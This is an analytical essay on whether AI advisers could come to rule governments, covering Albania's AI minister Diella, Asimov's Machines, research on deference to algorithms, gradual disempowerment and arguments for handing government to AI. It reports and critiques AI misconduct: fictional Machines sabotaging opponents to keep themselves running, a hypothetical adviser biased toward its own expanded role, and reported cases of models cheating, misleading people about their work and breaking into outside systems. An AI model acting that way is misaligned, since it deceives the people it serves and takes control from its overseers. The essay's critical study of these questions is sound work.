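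Even a simple formula could change who is in charge. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed one that calculates the interest rate from inflation and how far output is above or below its normal level. With inflation at 4% and output 1% above normal, it gives a rate of 7.5%. If a law made the formula binding, the rate-setting committee could no longer overrule it, though the legislature could still repeal the law. In 2015 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required the Federal Reserve to explain departures from a formula of this kind, but it never became law. The Federal Reserve would still have chosen the rate, but departing from the formula would have been harder.

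### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new government. It had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use public services online. Rama promised that public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, would become "100% incorruptible", DW reported. On 18 September Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, gave a speech in parliament saying it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Fortune (2025).

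Accounts of Diella's job differ. Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) says it includes deciding who wins public tenders. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* said the software would probably at least partly decide which bids to select, but noted that the government hadn't published the details. The details were still incomplete almost a year after the appointment, when IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Diella would "eventually" help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that the system had begun making decisions autonomously.

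Diella's documented work is more modest. In a video message reported in the Albanian article *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the avatar claimed to have had over 3 million interactions with the public and helped issue more than 160,000 documents. The message presented the overhaul of public procurement as a new task.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned the virtual minister. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that Diella was a software platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, so the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet.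 The decrees had made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. The court added that AI can't create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that responsibility stays with the official who has the legal power to decide, who can't use the technology as an excuse.

*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges thought the provisions were unconstitutional. The majority rejected the case largely because the decrees were not general rules that it could review in this kind of proceeding, so its decision doesn't amount to approval of how the government uses Diella.

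On the available evidence, Diella doesn't govern. Rama has legal responsibility for the system, and nothing public suggests that it could overrule him. But it might govern procurement officials if it began to rank bids. Officials might accept its rankings because rejecting the judgment of a supposedly incorruptible machine could make them look corrupt. The court's insistence on human responsibility gives them a reason to check the rankings, but doesn't guarantee that they would feel safe rejecting them.

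Even then, the people who set the criteria might have more control than the machine. Diella comes under the prime minister's office and the National Agency for Information Society, which developed it. Verfassungsblog found no parliamentary body responsible for overseeing it. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders, although Diella's development isn't among the contracts involved. Having software choose the winning bids instead of officials would do little to prevent corruption if a corrupt agency could alter the software.

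When Rama later announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, he promised that anyone with concerns would be able to follow the process and check it manually, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This would help losing bidders find mistakes, but they would have no control over the outcome unless someone also had the power to reverse a decision.

### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict" describes almost the opposite situation. In the mid-21st century, four Machines, one for each region of the world, calculate how to run the economy. They have no official power and only give advice. Their designers used simpler machines to help design more complex ones, through about ten rounds, and people can no longer check the results in detail.

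Stephen Byerley, the elected head of the world government, notices small failures that shouldn't happen. A steel company has produced too much, a canal is behind schedule, and a food plant has had to lay off workers. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are ignoring the Machines' advice to discredit them, and he wants to ban the movement.

The robot psychologist Susan Calvin instead explains the small failures as deliberate. The Machines can predict who will disobey and adjust their advice to allow for it. The failures make the movement's members lose their influence while doing as little harm as possible. Asimov's robots must never harm a human being, but the Machines have extended this rule to humanity as a whole. They protect themselves because they regard their own loss as the greatest danger to humanity. Byerley objects that people have lost any say in their future. Calvin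 replies that they never had one, because economic and social forces they didn't understand had always controlled them.

By Bostrom's definitions, the Machines look like oracles but act as sovereigns. Han's classification would class their advice as non-binding, but Byerley's disagreement doesn't change the outcome. If a factory manager ignores a recommendation, the Machines have already allowed for that, and he may lose his job.

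The Machines' control over their opponents is also power rather than authority in Raz's sense. An authority, for Raz, gives people directives to follow in place of their own judgement. The Machines arrange events so that their opponents lose their positions, whatever those people decide. The public also could not judge the Machines by their record, because Byerley mistakes their deliberate actions for errors.

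## How an adviser can come to rule

Asimov's Machines kept their position deliberately, by arranging for their opponents to fail. A machine that only answered questions might end up in much the same position without any plan. The argument for this is a chain of five claims:

1. The machine's advice is usually better than the official's own judgement.
2. An official who rejects the advice has to justify doing so, and usually can't.
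3. Officials who stop making the decisions themselves lose the skill, and eventually the staff, to check them.
4. The machine comes to choose which options officials see and to measure how well the chosen one worked.
5. Governments and companies that follow the advice gain an advantage over rivals that hesitate.

A machine adviser could come to rule without seeking power if people simply did what looked sensible at each step. They would keep every legal right they have now, but the machine would have authority in practice.

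Some evidence for the claim about better advice long predates modern AI. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies in which formulas were, on average, about 10% more accurate than people at predicting human health and behaviour. But researchers could check those predictions against what happened. Governing also involves choosing aims, and a machine's skill at finding likely tax fraud would not show that it could decide well how much privacy to give up to catch more of it. Officials might still trust it with that decision because it had been so good at finding fraud.

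### The minister who should always give way

Suppose a minister and a machine each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The machine is right 95% of the time and the minister 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 230 questions. The machine will be right on 190 of these and the minister on 40, so when they disagree, the machine is right about 83% of the time. A minister with no further information should defer to the machine every time they disagree, even though it will be wrong on 40 of those questions, because she can't tell which 40.

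Further information can justify overruling the machine. The minister should overrule it on questions where she knows her own judgement is more than 95% reliable. A minister who used to run prisons might reach that standard on a few questions about prisons. New evidence could also justify overruling the machine, but it would have to be about five times as likely to turn up if the machine were wrong as if it were right. Against a machine that was right 99% of the time, it would have to be about 25 times as likely. As the machine improves, the minister can still refuse its advice, but she will have good reason to do so less often.

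An official deciding whether to follow a machine's advice also has to think about blame. Wiener expected people to rely on machines to avoid it. When things go badly, she can point to the machine's record, but only if she followed its advice. She might therefore keep quiet even when she has a good reason to object, especially if the reason is hard to put into words.

### When the mistakes are about the adviser

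Deferring to the machine raises the share of right decisions from 80% to 95%, which looks like good government. But it becomes a problem if the machine's mistakes aren't spread evenly.

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 questions are about the machine's own role, such as whether to give it more data, whether to keep the team that checks its forecasts, or whether to buy a rival system. The machine gets all 40 wrong, each time in favour of relying on it more. It gets only ten of the other 960 wrong, so its overall accuracy is still 95%.

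The overall record of disagreements also looks the same as before, with the machine right in 190 of 230. On the 960 ordinary questions, the minister and the machine disagree 198 times, and the machine is right in 190 of those cases. On the 40 questions about the machine's role, they disagree 32 times, and the minister is right every time. A minister who relied on the overall averages would give way in all 32 cases, which affect how much control she keeps.

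To find the pattern, somebody would have to sort the questions by subject and know the right answers. A random check of 50 decisions would include only two about the machine's role on average, and about one check in eight would include none. Decisions about the machine's role are also unusually hard to score because, for example, a ministry that has dismissed its own forecasters doesn't find out what they would have noticed.

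A real machine is unlikely to be wrong about its role every time. A milder bias would do less damage but would be harder to find. Such a bias could also arise by accident. If developers train a system to give answers that officials rate highly, and officials like plans that save them work, the system may learn to recommend plans that leave more of the work to it. The mistakes could build on one another, because errors are harder to catch once the checking team has gone.

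### Losing the means to check

People may lose the skills they need to check a machine even before it takes over their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that when people expect a machine to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to train them. The shortage of trained people then makes automation more necessary.

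Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, describes the same process inside an office. An algorithm's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. Clerks seldom override it, partly because the institution discourages them and partly because they have forgotten how. Sorota's example is the Dutch government's use of automated systems to track welfare benefits with little human intervention, which led to false accusations of fraud against more than 20,000 families and helped bring down the government in 2021. The advice was not better than human judgement here, so people may defer to a machine even when the chain's opening claim is false. However, the ministers responsible did eventually lose office.

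Contracts can also keep officials from checking the models they use. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study involving child welfare caseworkers, found that language models on their own could not replicate how caseworkers reach decisions, which involves much discussion and revision. It warns that restrictive procurement contracts can make it hard for staff to learn about a model they use, and that staff may come to rely on it too much. The model's supplier would then gain influence over public decisions, whatever the model was like.

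*The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), by the philosopher John Danaher, describes a small-scale precedent in Amazon's warehouses for the claim that the machine will frame the options. An algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so different products end up side by side. This saves time and reduces waste, but workers depend on the algorithm to find items. They are free to ignore its directions and search the shelves themselves, but they would fill few orders.

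A ministry could end up in a similar position if one machine kept its records, drafted its laws and chose its measures of success. A minister who only ever sees three options can't choose a fourth. If the machine also reports the results, she depends on it to tell her when its own advice has failed. That dependence is probably the easiest to avoid, because the ministry can have someone else measure the results. But it would then have to pay for a second set of skills while the first seems to be working.

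The claim about rivals is more convincing for companies than for governments. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI systems more control, perhaps until they can't compete at all. Danaher gives the example of chess teams that combined people with computers, where top human players could be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer. But chess has a fixed aim and a quick result, and a company that loses money will eventually close, while a country can survive decades of mediocre policy. The pressure on governments to give AI systems more control would be strongest in areas like defence, where a rival's advantage could be dangerous. Faster technological change would add to that pressure.

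### Do people follow a machine's advice?

The minister example shows what people should do if they care only about being right on average, but in experiments they often do something else.

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with more than 2,300 participants. In some, participants predicted how well business students had done from their applications. In others, they ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. They then chose whether to earn a bonus from a statistical model's predictions or a person's, in most studies their own. The model was more accurate in every study. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the airline passengers. But participants who had watched the model make predictions, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Watching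 a person make larger mistakes had no comparable effect.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. People moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it when told it came from an algorithm, but only 30% when told it came from other people. In another experiment with 403 people, 88% of those offered a choice between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's chose the algorithm's. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% did.

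The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants generally didn't avoid the model until they had seen it make predictions. Logg and colleagues also show that part of people's apparent distrust of algorithms is attachment to their own opinions. If this is right, aversion to machines protects people from a bad adviser only when they see its errors. Dietvorst's participants saw the correct answer after each practice prediction, but ministers rarely get such feedback.

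Giving people a little control can also make them accept more advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found in three studies that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even slightly. Letting officials make small changes to a machine's advice might therefore increase its influence over larger decisions. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that people often preferred to have an algorithm decide, and cared more about the relative costs and benefits to themselves than about which decision-maker was more accurate. They also tended to stick with whichever decision-maker was the default, which fits Sorota's account of a recommendation becoming a rule.

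There is much less evidence about officials. In Logg and colleagues' last experiment, 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public estimated a man's weight and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than the public did, and were less accurate as a result. However, they were answering for a chance to win an iPad in a raffle and did not have to defend their forecasts to a parliament, as officials might.

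*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a preregistered experiment from November 2026, measured how well people tell good AI advice from bad. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They could tell the difference a little, but at best they were right about 64% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the AI. Giving them more detail or explanations changed how often they followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished the two.

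The minister's problem also arises with real people. An employer who saw these figures might reasonably tell staff to stop overriding the AI. Accuracy would rise to 75%, but nobody would catch the mistakes that staff had been catching.

People can also defer when they would do better not to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Having access to it nearly stopped people from saying they didn't know an answer. When they weren't paid for accuracy, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Paying for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and override it more often, but much of the effect remained.

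These two studies seem to disagree about whether people trust AI too much or too little. The quality of the advice explains some of this, because the same willingness to follow advice is too low when the AI is usually right and too high when it is usually wrong. In both studies, people were poor at adjusting to the quality of each answer. The payment result suggests that responsibility helps, though ministers answer for their decisions in a different way. A minister who expects to be blamed for a bad outcome may check the advice more carefully, or may follow the machine to have an excuse.

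Public evidence about political leaders' use of AI is mostly anecdotal. In March 2025, *New Scientist* obtained records showing that Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. That August, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. Neither case involved a leader who disagreed with a machine and gave way. Such a case would probably leave little public trace.

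### Government by algorithm

Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. People may still approve every decision in such a system. He argues that a legitimate public decision procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it. Because growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, he concludes that it threatens legitimacy, even if the decisions are good.

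Danaher thinks that forcing people to comply with an algorithm's decision is justified only if they can question the factors that led to it. He doesn't think it is enough for them to understand roughly what the system does, as when a taxpayer knows that an algorithm picks out likely tax evaders but not how. He adds that an algorithm may be too complex for any reviewer to follow. If only specialists can follow it, everyone else has to trust them, which replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts.

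Danaher wrote before chatbots could explain a recommendation in ordinary language. Fluent explanations may not solve the opacity problem, because they may not describe what produced the recommendation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations didn't make people any better at spotting bad advice. Danaher also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to help them understand the official systems. He doubts this would work, because people would then depend on the assistant and whoever made it.

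Danaher doesn't recommend getting rid of the algorithms, because they can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. His conclusion is pessimistic because he finds no way to accommodate them that clearly keeps both these benefits and the public's part in decisions.

### Gradual disempowerment

Danaher mainly asks whether decisions are legitimate, while Kulveit and colleagues ask why governments and markets serve people at all. They answer that it is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because states and companies have always needed people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out orders. If a government treats its people badly enough, its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. This dependence protects people, but we rarely notice it because no society has ever been without it.

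If AI systems did most of the work, they would also generate much of the tax revenue, and they could do much of the policing and administration. The state would then have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which depend less on taxing their people. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services might improve, so the change could be popular.

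One institution might not be able to make up for the failure of another. If people lost their jobs, the state could share out the income from AI, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to meet even their basic needs. That is a much stronger claim than that people would lose political influence, and it requires further assumptions about how AI systems and institutions would use their power.

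The argument is a prediction based on incentives, and the comparison with oil states only partly supports it. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions that already work may survive when the state needs its citizens less, although Norway still needs people to run its government and most of its economy.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, a society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people usually interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Jedlička expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect economic power to weaken it by shaping politics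 and culture.

Events in 2026 give Jedlička some support. American voters rejected data centres in dozens of places, and Albanian opposition politicians challenged the decrees on their country's AI minister in court. But people can organise against a building or an official appointment more easily than against a minister's habit of accepting recommendations. Resistance may therefore come too late to preserve the skills people would need to govern without the machine.

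### The argument from inferiority

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* reaches a similar conclusion by a shorter argument. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) On this view, AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will give them most of the decisions that matter. The systems will also be able to take on decisions nobody gave them by manipulating situations. People will then lose control of the future, and the future will be bad by human standards.

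The chain from advice to authority does not require the machine to manipulate anyone, so the step about manipulation is a separate claim. The last step is also separate, because people could lose control to a machine that looked after them well, though they would have no remedy if it stopped. Bales distinguishes "incapacitation", in which people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, from "disenfranchisement", in which humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. An adviser that everyone obeyed could cause disenfranchisement without incapacitation.

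AI Impacts' main counterargument is that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at its task, even when it makes many decisions for them. A spreadsheet can do more arithmetic in a second than its owner could in a lifetime, but the owner chooses the sum, knows what the answer is for and can change it. The number of decisions a machine makes is therefore a poor measure of its control.

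### Experts, rival advisers and voters

Much the same reply applies to human experts. Patients usually can't check a surgeon's reasoning, but surgeons don't rule them, because a patient can ask another surgeon and surgeons have no special say over taxes or schools. Danaher answers that relying on experts already reduces people's part in public decisions, and that data-driven systems could widen the gap between those who understand a decision and those who have to live with it.

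If machines were far more able than people, a second human opinion would be of little use, and a single machine might be the best adviser on every subject. The reply would still hold where people can easily judge the result. For example, people can see that traffic is crossing a bridge without understanding how a machine designed it, although they might need help to know whether the bridge will last. The reply fails where judging the advice takes as much ability as giving it.

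Competition between advisers could help with such cases. If three machines were each right 95% of the time and made independent mistakes, all three would agree on a wrong answer only once in 8,000 questions. They would disagree on about one question in seven, and the minister could look more closely at those. But machines that learned from similar data in similar ways might share a bias. If all three gave the same wrong answers to 40 questions in every 1,000, all about the proper role of AI advisers, the minister would see no disagreement to investigate.

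She might also be unable to choose between them. AI Impacts quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adult to ask, and a dishonest applicant can seem as reasonable in an interview as an honest one, so adding more applicants doesn't solve the problem.

The applicants could still criticise one another. The child might never find the clause in a contract that lets the manager keep the company, but could understand it once a rival pointed it out. Competition can therefore help even when advisers are far more able than the person they advise, if flaws are much easier to recognise than to find and at least one adviser has a reason to point them out. It would help less with a flaw that takes years of study to understand.

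Elections are a further safeguard because voters can dismiss a minister who defers too much, but voters who judge by results might instead dismiss one who defers too little. In the example, a minister who always followed her own judgement would make 150 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions than one who always deferred to the machine. An opponent could promise to listen to the machine and would probably get better results. The voters' best reason to object to deference would be the harm from the 40 decisions about the machine's role, but that harm is the hardest to see.

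Voters have more power when the dispute is about aims, such as how much unemployment to accept to keep inflation down. They can elect someone who will give the machine different instructions. This works however capable the machine is, as long as voters can understand the instructions, the machine follows them, and the government still has to respect the election result. Kulveit and colleagues' argument casts doubt on the last condition.

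## Whether a capable machine should be trusted to govern

People might end up obeying a machine without ever deciding to, but some writers think they should choose a handover, which means deliberately letting AI systems make important decisions without human approval of each one. The case for a handover has three premises: human governments often decide badly, a machine could avoid the faults that cause this, and people with power over others have a duty to decide as well as they can.

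### The case for machine rule

Bartlett (2016), in *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, takes the dismal record of human government as obvious and concentrates on its causes. Most people can hold only five to nine unrelated items in mind at once, yet a national leader has to deal with nearly 200 countries. People also get identity from their political side and enjoy the contest with the other one, which Bartlett blames for a good deal of violence. The United States also requires no evidence of competence from a president, although it tests people who want to drive a school bus.

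Parts of Bartlett's essay about human error are weak. A government has archives, computers and thousands of staff, so it doesn't depend on one person's short-term memory. Bartlett also prints a table of presidents' IQs from the "Lovenstein Institute", which exists only in an internet hoax from 2001.

The premise has better evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts became more confident but not more accurate as their expertise grew, and that they did not clearly beat even crude statistical extrapolation in any field. Good intentions don't prevent such mistakes. The Gates Foundation put $1.7 billion into small schools after a study of 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania found that the best ones tended to be small. The worst schools also tended to be small, because a few unusual pupils can shift a small school's average a long way.

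A machine wouldn't get tired, need campaign money or have relatives to enrich. It might also learn better than people do. Bartlett points out that almost no other human driver learns anything from a fatal crash on a slip road, but a network of self-driving cars could pass the lesson to every car. Government offices could share lessons in the same way, but a machine that had learned from biased decisions could also repeat the bias in every office at once. And Tetlock's results suggest that much of politics is hard to predict, so a machine could beat the experts and still often be wrong.

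The premise about duty draws on the political philosopher Jason Brennan's competence principle. Brennan holds that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, through incompetent or bad-faith decisions. A duty to decide competently requires a good method as well as effort. A doctor who ignored a reliable blood test and went by intuition would wrong her patients, however hard she tried. By the same reasoning, a minister who has a provably better way of deciding must use it, unless she has an overriding reason not to.

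This is a good argument for consulting a machine, but only once engineers have built one that is demonstrably accurate and ethically sound. Even then, a minister could fulfil the duty by taking the machine's suggestions seriously and testing her own opinions against them. The argument would support handing decisions over to the machine only if requiring human approval made them worse.

### Handing over to a better moral judge

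*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends that further premise. The essay is a personal guest post that Matthew Adelstein wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He expects AI systems to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution shaped people without regard for morality, whereas developers can choose what character to aim for. Very intelligent systems could also handle decisions that are too complicated or come too quickly for people.

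The systems would have to be morally reflective, changing their values in response to good arguments instead of preserving those of the 21st century. Past societies accepted slavery and torture, and ours probably makes serious moral mistakes too. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of one based on the correct theory, and that a future based on no particular theory would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On these figures, leaving people in charge would probably waste more than 99% of the future's potential value.

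These figures are guesses, and much of the argument depends on them. They are based on the assumption that most of the future's value lies in enormous numbers of digital minds, conscious beings that would run on computers, and nobody knows whether such minds are possible. If the difference between a good future and the best one is smaller, keeping people in charge gives up much less value.

The essay also argues against letting people veto a machine's decisions, which it compares to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison is only partly convincing, because chess players agree on the aim, while a political veto is often about what the aim should be. A better argument is that the moral advice people most need is likely to be the advice they most dislike. A slave-owning society might have consulted a wise machine about everything but ignored its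 advice on slavery. However, people would also reject the advice of a machine whose values had gone wrong, so their resistance doesn't show whether they or the machine are mistaken.

Bentham's Bulldog sets demanding conditions for handing government to AI systems. There should be strong evidence that they aren't scheming, and they should be good at philosophy, have stable preferences, remain open to changing their values, and be far more intelligent than people. They should first prove themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then spend a period advising on important decisions. No system of 2026 meets these conditions. He thinks Claude isn't coherent enough to be president, but suspects that if it were, he would prefer its decisions to most presidents'.

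### Can anyone check a machine's values?

One reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter asked an AI system to criticise it, and posted the result. The first objection, a good one, was that philosophers can't agree on the hardest moral questions, so they can't write a test to confirm that a machine has found the right answers. They could still judge how well the machine argues, as they do with one another. But no event would test a moral theory the way a bridge's standing or falling tests its design.

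Another reader asked why a machine aligned with human values, meaning one that reliably pursued them, would adopt a different morality. The conditions are in tension because a test before the handover would check the machine's values at that time, but a reflective machine is supposed to revise them. People would therefore have to verify how it changes its mind, which is harder than verifying what it values now.

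*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that researchers have no agreed way to test whether increasingly powerful AI systems would try to weaken people's control over them or take over completely. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether the models have merely been trained to do well on them. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

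Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assessed the danger from the company's own models. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, as their best guess, the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe.

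The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

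The finding that risk was low gives almost no support to machine rule. The models of 2026 were thought safe mainly because their capabilities were limited, but a machine fit to govern would have to be very capable. That reason may soon stop applying even to ordinary models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

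Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside computer systems in 2026. ITmedia reports that, in tests, a Claude model misled people about the quality of its own work.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that nobody should hand power to a misaligned machine, but considers this a reason to wait, not an objection in principle. In 500 years, he writes, we'll either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead. He is right that the lack of alignment methods may be temporary. But surviving for a while wouldn't show that we had solved alignment, because a system with bad aims might behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise.

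Better methods would also need independent people to apply them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that organisations like METR get access to AI companies only if company policy allows it, so they have far less independence than is expected of bank examiners. Governments could fix this with legislation long before anyone solves the scientific problem.

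### Who answers for the machine's mistakes?

An accountable institution lets outsiders see what it does, has to justify its decisions to them, and faces consequences if it performs badly. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) points out that these safeguards usually work separately. A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still question its governor and governments can appoint a new one. If a machine were far more capable than its overseers, all three safeguards could fail together, because each depends on people being able to judge the machine's performance.

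A defender of machine rule can answer that accountability has two purposes, punishing the guilty and preventing repeated mistakes. Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine, but engineers can correct an error in every copy of it, while politicians often repeat their predecessors' errors. This is a reasonable answer about prevention, provided somebody notices the error and can find its cause. But a family whose benefits the machine has wrongly stopped still needs someone who will hear their complaint and can reverse the decision.

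A government could keep a human official responsible for each decision, as Albania's Constitutional Court insisted in the case of Diella. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges could consider the estimate but not let it determine the sentence, and they had to receive warnings about the program's limitations.

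This left the judge responsible, but the program was hard to check because its developer kept the method a trade secret. Rost adds that later research found COMPAS no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. Even a simple program can therefore influence prison sentences when its performance doesn't justify it. A judge could at least compare COMPAS's assessment of the defendant with her own, but an official responsible for a far more capable machine might have no useful assessment to compare.

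### Citizens' say and the benevolent master

The public might not accept even a machine with good values and an excellent record. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a full legitimacy crisis. People want power to follow rules they recognise, for reasons they can understand, and they want ways to challenge it. Abiri therefore proposes that institutions people already regard as authoritative should set the rules for AI.

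Abiri treats legitimacy as a matter of what people recognise, whereas Estlund asks whether an expert has any right to be the boss. A clever machine might persuade everyone to accept its rule without acquiring that right. According to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), legitimacy depends on the structure of accountability around a decision rather than the decision's quality, so better decisions alone would not make a machine's rule legitimate.

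The same work points out that people not yet born must live with today's decisions without having consented to them. This is a problem for democracies too, and Bentham's Bulldog builds on it. If most future beings are digital, a government elected only by humans would exclude most of the population. Giving digital minds the vote would correct this, but there could be so many of them that it would also hand them control of the government. He adds that we already elect representatives and don't let children vote, and that democracy may be valuable only because of its results.

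These comparisons don't support a permanent handover, because voters can dismiss a representative and children grow up. The argument about numbers is more serious, but only if digital minds turn out to be conscious and AI systems would treat them better than people would. If so, humans would have a strong reason to share power, but it wouldn't follow that they should give up all say over their own lives.

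Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which people keep the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of space. This would preserve a lot of what people care about, but it would depend on the AI systems still honouring the agreement once they were much more powerful than people.

That dependence is the central problem in the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it, as with a slave whose owner is kind. Reformers normally reduce such power by changing an institution's rules or replacing its leaders, but Rost argues that these remedies don't help when the power comes from the difference in ability itself.

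A reader of Forethought's newsletter replied that most people already have almost no influence over the state and could have freer lives than today under a benevolent emperor. The reader is right that running your own life is different from helping to run a country, and many people might prefer the first. But the emperor's subjects would keep their freedom only as long as he remained benevolent, and they would have no way to make sure he did.

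Rome had an earlier, more limited arrangement in which it could appoint a dictator with sweeping powers for at most six months in an emergency. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't.

A very capable machine might not face any such pressure, so Rost looks for other reasons it would accept limits it could break. Its values might make it accept them, but that assumes someone has solved alignment. Engineers might build limits that no intelligence could get around, but nobody has shown how to do this. The machine might also conclude that it governs better if people trust it. That would be the most hopeful case, but people would depend on it never changing its mind.

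Rost's analysis assumes a single machine, but several machines that checked one another might dominate people less. Rost also tests the machine against theories that assume citizens can understand their rulers, so it is partly bound to fail. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for central banks, courts and the European Commission. Someone who cares only about results can still reject Pettit's theory, but they would need a way to find out whether the results were good.

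### Who controls the machine, and for how long?

The objection I find hardest to answer on behalf of machine rule is less philosophical.

Whoever can alter a governing AI can rule through it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that the states and companies that own AI systems can rewrite them completely, which nobody can do to a human official. Capturing an ordinary government requires winning over many separate people, but if one AI system ran every department, anyone who captured that system would control the whole government.

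Giving digital minds the vote could make this worse. In a country with 50 million human voters, a company that ran 60 million copies of its own model would then control a majority of the votes.

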